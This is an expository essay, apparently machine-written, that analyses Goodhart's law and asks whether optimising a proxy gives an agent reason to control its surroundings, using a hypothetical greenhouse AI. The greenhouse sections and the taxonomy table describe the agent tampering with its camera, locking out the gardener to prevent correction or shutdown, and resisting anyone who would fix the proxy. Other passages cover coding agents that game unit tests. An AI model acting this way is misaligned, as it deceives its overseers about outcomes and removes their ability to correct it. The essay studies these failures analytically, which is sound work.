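# How optimising a proxy can give an agent reason to control its surroundings

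## What a proxy is, and what it means to control one's surroundings

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. For example, people use test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. The philosopher Neth gives these examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* and grants that proxies help people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. But optimising hard for a proxy may raise the number without improving what it stands for.

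Social scientists have studied that failure for about fifty years. Researchers in artificial intelligence also ask whether optimising a proxy gives an agent a reason to control its surroundings. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program.

### Targets, proxies and pressure

The target, V, is what someone really wants. The proxy, U, is the measurable stand-in that someone optimises. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two mundane examples of why they differ. Journal editors would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but nobody has that information in time, and a standardised test has room for only so many questions. Neth distinguishes several ways in which a proxy can differ from the target. It may leave out some of the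 features that matter. It may include all of them but weight them crudely, as x + y where the true value is αx + βy. Or it may track a different feature that merely correlates with what people care about.

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system receives a number called the reward after it acts, and training adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. The reward is usually a proxy. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), designers find the intended goal hard to specify and measure, so they give the system an approximate goal that is easier to measure and seems likely to correlate with the intended one.

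Correlation is a weaker assurance than it looks. Suppose the records show U and V rising and falling together. It still does not follow that the policy with the highest expected U also has the highest expected V:

$$\pi^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \;\not\Rightarrow\; \pi^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V]$$

Here π is a policy and the expectation is the average result of following it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the correlation describes observed outcomes, whereas the expectations concern what each policy would bring about. An agent may have policies available that do not appear in the records. The paper also cautions that some proxies never become harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt the target.

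Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects options for a high proxy value. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model it as a cut-off: only states of the world s whose proxy value U(s) is at least c are allowed, so raising c means selecting harder. It can also be pictured as drawing candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest score. On average, the best of 10 lands near the 91st percentile of the score distribution, and the best of 1,000 near the 99.9th.

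### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about proxies under pressure comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly adopted targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and incomes had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the authorities had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and, unlike the Lucas critique in economics, on no deeper analysis.

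The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law about public statistics, arguably before Goodhart. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote him, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the measure that people have started to aim at, which is U, not V.

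Researchers in economics, machine learning and ecology have described similar failures under other names. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) proposes that a single mechanism unifies them. It calls them "proxy failure" and describes this as an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. Manheim and Garrabrant had earlier distinguished at least four mechanisms, now the standard variants of Goodhart's law.

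In Goodhart's sentence, a central bank first uses a regularity to control the economy, and then the regularity fails. This report considers the reverse order, in which an agent first optimises a proxy, which can give it a reason to want more control.

### Proxy as guide, proxy as goal

An agent can treat a proxy U as a guide or as a goal. The proxy is a guide if the agent wants V and uses U to find it, and a goal if the agent wants a high U for its own sake, whatever happens to V.

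The difference may not show while U and V move together, but it does when they diverge and the agent can tell. A chess player who counts the pieces on each side as a guide to her position will give up her queen for a forced checkmate, while a player who simply wanted to own the most pieces would not. Saying that a program "wants" something is shorthand for a pattern of this kind in its choices. Whether AI systems fit the pattern well enough to count as maximisers of anything is controversial, as Neth notes before setting the debate aside.

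Designers cannot tell which case they are in from the training reward alone. A system trained on U may end up with U as its goal. It may instead have V as its goal and treat U as evidence about V, or have some third goal whose pursuit happened to earn reward during training.

People also come to treat a guide as a goal. Neth uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term "value capture" for cases where simplified metrics replace complex values and distort them. Something similar happened to Goodhart's central bankers, who came to want a number they had first used as a guide to inflation. According to *Goodhart's law*, authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and they may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate, to claim success.

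The distinction also affects what counts as a failure, and for whom. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relationship between the proxy and a goal "which the optimizer intends". That definition suits an optimiser that uses the proxy as a guide, because it loses something when the relationship collapses. An agent whose goal is U loses nothing that it wants, and the loss falls instead on whoever wanted V.

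### Where an agent gets its proxy

Often a designer has a target, uses a proxy as a guide to it, and gives the proxy to an agent that may treat it as a goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recounts an older example with human agents. The authorities in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and offered a reward for rat tails. Residents wanted the reward, so they cut off the tails and let the rats go, perhaps to increase the future supply of tails. If that was their reason, the proxy had given them an interest in having more rats, the opposite of what the authorities wanted.

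An agent can also adopt a proxy of its own, because working directly towards a complex goal often takes too much computation and energy. *The sterile society*, a paper on evolution and behaviour, argues that living systems therefore tend to follow simpler indicators that correlate with the outcomes they need. Similarly, a computer program that plans far ahead cannot trace every consequence of every move, so it may score intermediate positions by a rough measure and aim for those that score well.

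The origin of a proxy does not determine whether an agent treats it as evidence about its goal or as a goal in itself. A designer may build a system to treat its score only as evidence, and an agent that adopted a proxy as a convenient shortcut can come to pursue it for its own sake.

### Three things "control" can mean

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the loss of control to AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their view, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as enough capacity to cope with disturbances, which are anything in the environment that gets in the way. They borrow the term "requisite variety" for this capacity.

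An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else, as a traveller wants a ticket. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable would help it reach its objective. Control-seeking is acting to gain or keep influence over resources, other agents or the agent's own correction. An agent can have a control incentive without seeking control, because it lacks the means, because the drawbacks of acting outweigh the benefits, or because its designers have ruled the action out.

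"Controlling one's surroundings" can mean reducing variation in the world, as a laboratory does when it keeps its rooms at a constant temperature. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the agent needs less capacity because fewer disturbances reach it. Others don't necessarily lose anything, although they may if they valued the variety.

An agent can instead take control of the measuring process, which is everything between the state of the world and the recorded value of U: the sensors, the graders, the records and the people who run them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a simple case, which they call metric manipulation, in which a teacher changes students' grades without changing what they have learned. Altering the measuring process to raise one's score is usually called tampering. It is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way the designer did not intend. But an agent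 could also take control of an instrument to make it more accurate, for example by cleaning a dirty lens.

Control can also mean power, which involves gaining resources such as money, energy or computing capacity, and blocking interference by others, including attempts to correct the agent or switch it off. Most warnings about AI systems that seek control are about this kind. But harm alone does not establish that an AI has gained such power. Chin and colleagues point out that disruption by AI can cause people to lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining control.

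### A greenhouse

In an invented example, a greenhouse owner installs an AI agent to look after a hundred plants. She wants healthy plants, so V is the number of healthy plants. The agent cannot inspect roots or test for disease. It sees a greenness score U, from 0 to 100, which a program computes every hour from a ceiling camera's picture.

On ordinary days the score is a fair indicator of plant health, because sick plants turn yellow or brown. But it can also change when the plants' health has not. A passing cloud lowers it, algae on the benches raise it, and a healthy tomato plant loses points as its fruit ripens.

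The agent runs the water, heating, blinds, lamps and door lock, and has a mechanical arm for moving pots. A gardener comes in each morning to prune the plants and check the equipment. If she dislikes what she finds, she can change the agent's settings or switch it off.

Besides tending the plants, the agent can do the following:

- Fix the lighting. It closes the blinds and runs the lamps at a constant brightness, so that clouds no longer affect the score. This reduces variation in the world.
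- Alter the camera. It places a green filter over the lens, which sends the score close to 100 and does nothing for the plants. This takes over the measuring process.
- Lock out the gardener. She can then neither remove the filter nor switch the agent off. This blocks interference.

An agent that wants healthy plants and understands what the filter does gains nothing by fitting it, and would no longer be able to see disease. If the agent wants a high score instead, fitting the filter fully achieves that goal, even if the plants die.

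The lighting is harder to interpret. An agent that uses the score as a guide might keep the lighting constant so that a fall in the score would indicate a problem with the plants. An agent that has the score as its goal might also keep the lighting constant, at whatever tint makes the leaves look greenest. Either agent might even lock the door, the first to protect seedlings from a careless gardener and the second to protect the filter. Someone who sees only the locked door therefore cannot tell which agent is inside.

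People disagree about which of these actions to expect from an agent like this one, and four views stand out. The first is that a useful proxy gives an agent reason to keep the world stable, because the score tracks the target only while conditions stay close to those in which the link held. The second is that an agent whose reward depends on a measure gains by taking over whatever produces that measure. The third is more general, and its defenders support it with theorems about power-seeking. It holds that an agent with any wrong objective will seek control if it pursues that objective hard enough. The fourth view, held by sceptics, is that most proxy failures are ordinary mistakes of selection or prediction, which give an agent no reason to seek control of anything.

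## Four ways a proxy fails, and what each gives an agent reason to do

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that a proxy can lose its link to the target in at least four ways, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later kept the four categories and divided some into narrower cases.

The taxonomy classifies the ways the link between U and V can break. What an agent has reason to do when it breaks depends on whether the agent uses U as a guide to V or pursues U as its goal. Neither researcher works this out for each variant, so the claims below about what an agent would gain are inferences from the models unless a source is named.

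### Regressional Goodhart

Suppose the greenhouse agent wants to take cuttings from its healthiest plant. It has the camera program score each of the hundred plants separately, and it picks the one with the highest score. That plant is probably healthy, but it was probably also lucky, in that a reflection or a gap in the clouds made its leaves look greener than they were.

MIRI's *New paper*, Garrabrant's announcement of the work with Manheim, gives the model:

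$$U = V + X$$

Here X is noise. An option with a large U will probably have both a large V and a large X, so V will tend to fall short of U. Height helps in basketball, for instance, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who is only 6'3".

How far V falls short depends on how noisy the proxy is. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the target value to expect when the proxy value is u:

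$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

Intuitively, the optimisation divides between the target and the noise in proportion to their variances.

The same formula covers picking the best of n options. Let i be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Then the chosen option has, on average:

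$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{best}}] = i\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}] = \frac{i\,\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}}$$

With σ_V fixed at 1, the results are:

| Options | Noise (σ_X) | Expected proxy U | Expected target V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
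| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |

When an agent picks the highest-scoring of 100 plants, halving the noise raises the plant's expected health from 1.77 to 2.24 and lowers its expected score from 3.55 to 2.80. An agent that wants a healthy plant therefore gains from reducing noise, and the gain grows with the number of plants it chooses from, from 0.29 with 10 plants to 0.47 with 100 and 0.61 with 1,000. An agent that wants a high score loses from the same change, so it would prefer a worse camera. At σ_X = 2, the highest-scoring of 100 plants has an expected score of 5.61 but an expected health of only 1.12.

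But noise helps the agent that wants a high score only if the lucky reading is the one recorded. If the program photographs the chosen plant again and records the new score, the earlier luck doesn't carry over and the expected new score is the plant's expected V, so both agents gain from removing noise before they choose. The greenhouse program computes a new score every hour, so an agent that wants high scores all season has much the same reason to remove misleading shadows as an agent that wants healthy plants.

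The agent can also reduce noise without controlling its surroundings. Instead of keeping the lighting constant, it could take four pictures at different hours and average them. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the standard deviation of the noise, which is the improvement from 1 to 0.5 in the table. The agent has reason to get information, and it will control its surroundings for this purpose only where that is easier than looking again.

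#### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a term that the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006). Their paper, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who takes value estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased.

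The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's illustration. Three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimate of each has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 30 such options, it would be about 2.04.

The proposed remedy is Bayesian. The decision maker starts with a prior, which is a view of how good options usually are, and pulls each estimate towards it, more strongly the noisier the estimate is. If every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, they all shrink alike and their ranking doesn't change, so the agent no longer expects too much but still picks the same plant.

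The correction has a larger effect when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest raw estimate will probably choose a bad one (about nine times in ten, if the errors are normal and independent). An agent that wants V has reason to distrust or investigate options with such noisy estimates, while an agent that wants a high recorded estimate has reason to seek them out.

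Sometimes an agent can correct almost all of a proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it acts on, describes a target with a variance of 1 and a proxy that equals the target plus or minus 10, with even odds. If the proxy reads 9.3, the target is almost certainly −0.7, and the agent can subtract the extra 10 without touching the instrument. *Embedded Agency* also warns that Bayesian estimates are often too hard to compute, and that they deserve trust only if the agent's assumptions about the world include something close to the truth.

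Gao and colleagues note that when regressional Goodhart is the only effect present, the expected target always rises with the proxy, so the option with the highest U is still the best choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, the relationship can turn negative among the top values. Under normally distributed noise, though, an agent that wants V has no reason to limit how hard it optimises U and only a modest reason to tidy its surroundings.

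### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, a very high proxy value may occur only in unusual conditions, where the correlation that people saw in ordinary cases no longer holds. MIRI's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who grew to 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet, although the trend in ordinary heights would predict that he was a superb basketball player.

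Garrabrant also has a mathematical example. U and V follow a normal distribution and are positively correlated, but only points inside a circle are possible. Take a correlation of 0.8, a standard deviation of 1 for each variable, and the limit

$$U^2 + V^2 \le 25$$

At U = 3 the limit hardly matters, and the expected V is about 2.4 (0.8 × 3). The expected V peaks at about 2.7 near U = 3.7, then drops to about 2.0 at U = 4.5. At U = 5 the only point left in the circle has V = 0, although extending the earlier trend would give 4.

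Ordinary data gives no sign of this. The best of 1,000 random draws typically has a U of about 3.2, where V is still rising. Random draws would practically never reach U = 5, but an agent that can build an option to meet a target may reach it directly. *Embedded Agency* describes this suddenness as the frightening part, since weak optimisation may show no breakdown.

Suppose each plant in the greenhouse has a limited supply of sugar to divide between its leaves and roots. Healthy plants usually have plenty of both, so green leaves go with good roots. An agent that maximises greenness gets plants that have put all their sugar into their leaves.

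#### Restraint or control

For an agent that wants healthy plants, the obvious response is to stop early, which requires no power over anything. Going from U = 3 to U = 3.7 gains it only about 0.3 of V, and going on to 5 would lose everything. An agent that doesn't know where the boundary lies has even more reason to settle for a good score it has seen work before. *Embedded Agency* discusses a formal version, quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options.

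The same agent could instead push the boundary outwards. If the circle's radius were 10 instead of 5, U = 5 would go with a V of about 4, as expected from the trend. In the greenhouse, this might mean using more lamps and electricity so that plants can grow plenty of both leaves and roots. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire resources, but the proxy's failure doesn't create that reason. An agent that could see V directly would also have it, since its best possible V would rise from 5 to 10.

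An agent that wants a high score also gains from a wider circle, but it has no use for restraint. It goes to U = 5 whatever happens to the roots, and to U = 10 with a radius of 10. If the owner limits greenness to protect her plants, the limit hinders this agent but helps the other.

#### Two ways of going wrong at the extremes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In one, model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the agent has learned too simple a version of it. For example, it may have fitted a straight line because the true relationship curved only slightly over the observed range. Selecting for high values then leads into a region where the line no longer fits.

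In a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes past some boundary. An agent that has learned the relationship perfectly before that boundary may still be wrong beyond it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. In the greenhouse, extra water might make leaves greener up to a point, after which it mostly feeds the algae on the benches.

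An agent that wants V has reason to respond differently in the two cases. More varied data would repair an insufficient model, so the agent has reason to experiment outside its usual conditions rather than narrow them. To guard against a change of regime, the agent needs to know where the boundary is or stay away from it, and only this second response resembles wanting to keep the world as it is.

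Gao and colleagues give a hypothetical example of this pattern in AI training. They suppose that longer answers were always better in the data used to train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model may infer that longer answers are better at any length. A chatbot trained against it then writes longer answers than any in the original data, and quality stops improving.

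### Causal Goodhart

*Embedded Agency* illustrates causal Goodhart with the example of carrying an umbrella, which is correlated with rain but doesn't cause it. In MIRI's model, the goal V causes the proxy U, or a third factor causes both, so the two are correlated. Raising U by a route that doesn't pass through V will then fail to raise V.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as painting a plant green. The regressional and extremal variants can occur when an agent only selects from what already exists, such as by choosing the greenest of a hundred plants without changing any of them.

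In the greenhouse the intended route from health to score is a chain:

$$V \;\to\; \text{leaf colour} \;\to\; \text{picture} \;\to\; U$$

Other causes can enter at every link after the first:

- Green dye changes leaf colour without changing health.
- Algae, ripening fruit, the tint of the lamps and a filter over the lens all change the picture without changing the leaves.
- Someone with access to the program can change the stored number without changing the picture.

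The dye and the filter are what Manheim and Garrabrant call intermediary interventions, because they set a variable in the middle of the chain. Once the agent has fixed that variable, the score no longer depends on health. Overwriting the number is metric manipulation, as when the teacher alters grades.

Their remaining case is less obvious because the agent does nothing dishonest. It intervenes on a cause that the target and the proxy share. They describe a teacher whose students take two correlated tests. The teacher trains general test-taking skill, which raises both scores but makes one a poorer guide to the other. Suppose each score is the shared skill, with a variance of 1, plus a separate error with a variance of 0.25. The correlation between the tests is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If training brings every student to the same high level of skill, only the errors still vary and the correlation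 falls to zero, so the proxy is no longer informative even though the students are no worse off.

The greenhouse agent would do something similar by watering every plant perfectly. Yellow leaves usually meant a dry plant before the agent did this. Afterwards, the remaining differences in colour come from fruit, shadows and variety, so the score is little help in finding the plants that need attention. Controlling a common cause can therefore remove the correlation that made the proxy useful. An agent that wants V would still water the plants to keep them healthy, but it would then have reason to look for another measure.

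#### Closing the routes, or using them

An agent that wants V has reason to keep dye, algae and filters from affecting its score. This control incentive over the measuring process comes from wanting the measure to be accurate. The agent can often allow for a disturbance without removing it, which weakens the incentive. For example, it knows when it has changed the lamps and can correct for the tint. It has reason to block a disturbance mainly when the disturbance is hard to see or somebody else controls it.

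An agent that wants U has reason to get it in the easiest way. Dyeing the leaves may be easier than growing healthy plants, using the filter may be easier than dyeing, and editing the number may be easier than either. The agent also has reason to keep its chosen method available, which matters if the gardener is likely to notice the filter.

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a write-up of a class project at Stanford University, gives a formal condition for this kind of failure. The agent must be able to affect some variable whose increase raises the proxy or the target without raising the other. In one example, an agent has a fixed budget to spend on N people, and its proxy is the average amount spent per person. The true goal also includes a large penalty for changing N. If the agent can influence N, it gets the highest proxy score by reducing N to one and spending the whole budget on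 the remaining person.

In that example, a carelessly chosen average could give an agent a reason to do something drastic to the people around it, but only if the agent wants the average for its own sake and has the power to change the population. Influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark an agent's decisions and goals, can help determine whether an agent has an incentive to use a particular route.

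Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart can happen even with no uncertainty and a correct understanding of the causal relationships. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. An agent that wants V would account for its own effect in advance, whereas an agent that wants U may understand the causes perfectly and use that understanding to find the filter.

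### Adversarial Goodhart

The greenhouse agent also buys plants. A supplier offers crates of seedlings, and the agent accepts the greenest. The supplier wants to get rid of old stock.

In this case, someone optimises U as a proxy for V, and a second party has its own goal, W. MIRI treats W as naturally opposed to V because both depend on the same resources. If the second party knows about the proxy, it gains by making high values of U coincide with high values of W. High values of U then stop coinciding with high values of V. An everyday example is aspiring basketball players lying about their height.

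The supplier doesn't have to touch a single leaf. Manheim and Garrabrant have a model, which they name after Campbell's law, in which selection alone is enough. The agent's measure is the health of a crate plus an error X, which is how much greener the crate looks than it should. The supplier's goal is to unload old stock, and it selects crates for the product of that goal and X:

$$M_{\text{agent}} = V + X \qquad\qquad M_{\text{supplier}} = W \cdot X$$

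A product is high when both factors are high or both are low, so if X is centred on zero, the supplier offers two kinds of crate: old stock that looks greener than it is, and fresh stock that looks worse than it is. Together, these don't favour old stock. The agent then completes the supplier's work by picking the greenest crates, which tend to have a high X, and most of those are old.

Incentives can produce the same result. If the agent pays a bonus for greenness, the supplier pursues the agent's measure as well as its original goal. It looks for a cause of greenness that the agent had ignored because it had always been constant, such as the dose of fertiliser in the week before delivery. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

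#### Who the opponent is

An agent that wants healthy plants has reason to inspect the supplier's crates, stop buying from a supplier that cheats, and keep its measure secret. Garrabrant suggests secrecy, such as not telling employees which metrics their employer uses to evaluate them, but doubts it would work against a superintelligent adversary. So an agent with entirely good aims can have reason to watch other people, exclude them, and withhold information from them. Of the four variants, this one gives an agent that wants V the most direct reason to seek control over others.

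Garrabrant also suggests that the agent could choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have little or no influence over the world that maximises it. Suppose someone has a complicated goal that includes going to Mars. A complicated search for a plan gives adversaries many places to add something of their own. If the search aims only to reach Mars as fast as possible, a plan with such additions may lose to a faster one without them. But Garrabrant insists that this is not a good solution, only the one he has. The fastest trip may involve accelerations that kill the passengers, which is another case of extremal Goodhart. So for an agent that wants V, optimising a simple proxy hard to keep out adversaries conflicts with the restraint that protects against extremal Goodhart.

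A supplier that dyes its seedlings works against the owner but helps an agent that wants a high score. The agent's opponent is anyone who would correct the proxy, which in the greenhouse means the gardener who would take the filter off the lens or the owner who would switch to a better camera. To the owner, the agent is now the adversary. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" in this sense when they say that adversarial Goodhart occurs if the AI system actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect to see it in their experiments because they judged their models too weak.

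*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about AI systems and human override, takes that further by suggesting that the easiest way for a capable optimiser to increase a proxy may be to influence the humans who define and enforce it. The paper presents this as its own inference, not a finding of Gao and colleagues. The inference is reasonable for an agent that wants U and can easily influence those people, but it doesn't follow for an agent that wants V, because silencing them would usually deprive it of a source of evidence.

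"Usually" is needed because such an agent may come to think it has nothing left to learn. Arbital describes designers who build an AI to treat U as an estimate of a formally defined target, T, and hope that T captures V. While the AI is uncertain about T, it treats human behaviour as evidence, so it changes its plans when someone shouts "stop". Later it learns all there is to know about T. If the definition was faulty, T still differs from V, but the AI can no longer learn anything about T from the shouting. An agent that treats its proxy as only an estimate can therefore still end up ignoring the people who could correct it, because the target being estimated is wrong.

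Adversaries can also come from an agent's own search. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large enough space of possibilities is bound to include some that implement adversarial strategies. It adds that this failure is hard to observe early, because an adversary would rather wait until testing is over. An agent that wants V may therefore have reason to monitor the products of its own search as well as its suppliers.

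### Disputes about the taxonomy

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects, among other things, that the categories are of different kinds. Regressional and extremal Goodhart have statistical definitions, and perhaps causal Goodhart does too, but adversarial Goodhart is defined in terms of agents. This makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The post's author has more or less accepted this, because the phenomenon has many sides and no single formalism seems to capture it.

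The author also finds the adversarial category too broad. Replying under the post, Manheim agreed that it was less clear than the others and needed more work. He added that, according to his later research, every failure involving many agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The joint paper had already acknowledged that adversaries work through the other three variants. The supplier above does this when it exploits noise through its choice of crates and opens a causal route with its fertiliser.

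*A Model of Goodhart's Law* separates the mechanisms by which a proxy fails from the processes that set them off. The mechanisms are regressional error, extremal breakdown, tampering by the agent, and changes in the environment that the agent did not cause. The processes are "naive", where an agent honestly tries to raise the proxy, and "adversarial", where an agent with a conflicting goal exploits it. This scheme is tidier, but the division between naive and adversarial is not the same as the one between guide and goal. An agent that honestly tries to raise U for its own sake counts as naive, and it may still fit the filter.

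Another objection is that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all. *Some Comments* argues that nothing has collapsed if U is as imperfect a measure after selection as it was before. The best-of-n table supports this. When σ_X is 1, the expected target is half the expected proxy for 10, 100 and 1,000 options, although the absolute shortfall grows. Manheim and Garrabrant include the variant because it is the one effect nobody can avoid with an inexact measure. These points can both be true, and neither changes what an agent has reason to do about noise.

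Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats every Goodhart failure as an agent's mistaken belief about a causal diagram. The agent may be wrong about which variables affect which, about the form of the relationships, or about how the random parts are distributed. On this view, an agent that maximises expected value runs into Goodhart problems only through ignorance or lack of computing power. If it built windmills that slowed the wind, that would count as a failure to foresee the effect of its own actions.

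This explains well how an agent that wants V goes wrong. But Mateusz defines a failure as a case where learning the result shows us that we should have intervened differently. By that definition, an agent that wants U and fits the filter has not failed. If anyone made a mistake, it was the owner who gave the agent the score as a goal.

People use these labels loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies them to reward hacking by AI coding agents. It classifies 2,243 recorded runs with "hollow" implementations as extremal Goodhart, because the agents satisfied the check on their work to a pathological degree. One could as easily call those runs causal, since the agents passed the check without producing working code. In the paper's own causal example, a language model writes passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) but skips the development work that normally makes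 passing tests a sign of correct code.

Taking over a reward signal is even harder to classify. *Embedded Agency* suggests that it might be extremal, causal, a fifth type or something else, while *Some Comments* considers treating it as adversarial. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal alternative and observes that Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases without fully formalising the law. The ambiguity matters less for the question of control, because an agent that fits the filter is doing the same thing for the same reason whichever label applies.

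According to *Embedded Agency*, the variants tend to appear as optimisation power increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. For an agent that wants V, the reason to improve measurement would then arise first, and the reason to watch other agents last. The reasons in the following table are inferences from the models. They describe what an agent would gain from an action, without implying that it could take the action or would find it worthwhile overall.

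| Variant | Proxy as guide: the agent wants V | Proxy as goal: the agent wants U |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Reduce noise, take more readings, distrust noisy options; the gain grows with optimisation pressure | Keep or add noise if the lucky reading is the one that counts; otherwise reduce it |
| Extremal | Stop early, stay in familiar conditions or test new ones carefully; widen resource limits | Go to the extreme; widen resource limits and remove any cap on the score |
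| Causal | Close the routes that bypass V, or correct for them | Use the cheapest route that bypasses V, and keep it open |
| Adversarial | Watch or exclude those who exploit the measure, or hide it from them; keep those who can correct it while there is more to learn | Welcome those who inflate the score; resist whoever would correct it |

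## The view that a useful proxy gives reason to keep the world stable

An agent that wants V has reason to stay in conditions where its proxy has worked before. On the first of the four views, it also has reason to stop those conditions from changing.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of patients with asthma, who had a lower predicted risk of pneumonia because doctors were already treating them more aggressively. The prediction stays accurate only while doctors keep doing this, so someone who uses it to decide how many hospital beds to set aside benefits if doctors don't change how they treat these patients.

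The argument is strongest when the agent can't easily observe V. It may then fail to notice that the link between U and V has weakened, and keep making bad choices for a long time. To relearn the link, it would need new observations of V, which it lacks, but it can avoid needing them if it can hold the conditions fixed.

Work in cybernetics, political history and machine learning supports this view. Most of it is about regulation, government or prediction, so claims about Goodhart's law usually have to be inferred from its findings.

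### Requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He asked how many different responses a regulator needs. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. If it responds the same way to two disturbances that have different effects, it gets two different results. Ashby (1956) concluded in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that "only variety can destroy variety", meaning that a regulator needs more varied responses to counter more varied disturbances.

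The reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as an inequality. With H for variety, which is the logarithm of the number of distinct states, it reads:

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - H(R) - K$$

D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses, and E for the values the regulated quantity ends up taking. K is buffering, meaning any passive reduction in variety, such as a thick wall that evens out the temperature.

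Suppose the greenhouse agent wants to keep the error in its score constant so that it can subtract that error. The weather produces eight kinds of light, each of which shifts the score by a different amount, and the agent knows four corrections. At least two different errors must remain. In bits, the variety of the light is 3 and the variety of the corrections is 2, which leaves at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit of variety in the error. To make the error constant, the agent can learn four more corrections or hang a shade cloth that reduces the eight kinds of light to four.

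Using the shade cloth is a small example of controlling one's surroundings, and an agent that can't learn enough corrections has a reason to do it. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent inside its environment must be smaller than that environment, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. Its list of corrections will therefore always leave out some disturbances.

But Ashby's law only sets a minimum on the variety that remains. It doesn't determine whether adding corrections or reducing disturbances would take less effort. Most of the variety in the world also has no effect on any particular score, so the agent doesn't need to correct for things like the colour of the gardener's boots.

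### Forests that fitted the tables

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described governments that reduced variety in the places they ruled. He called a place "legible" if officials could understand it from a distance, helped by arrangements such as permanent surnames, uniform land tenure and straight streets. His first example is scientific forestry, which developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century.

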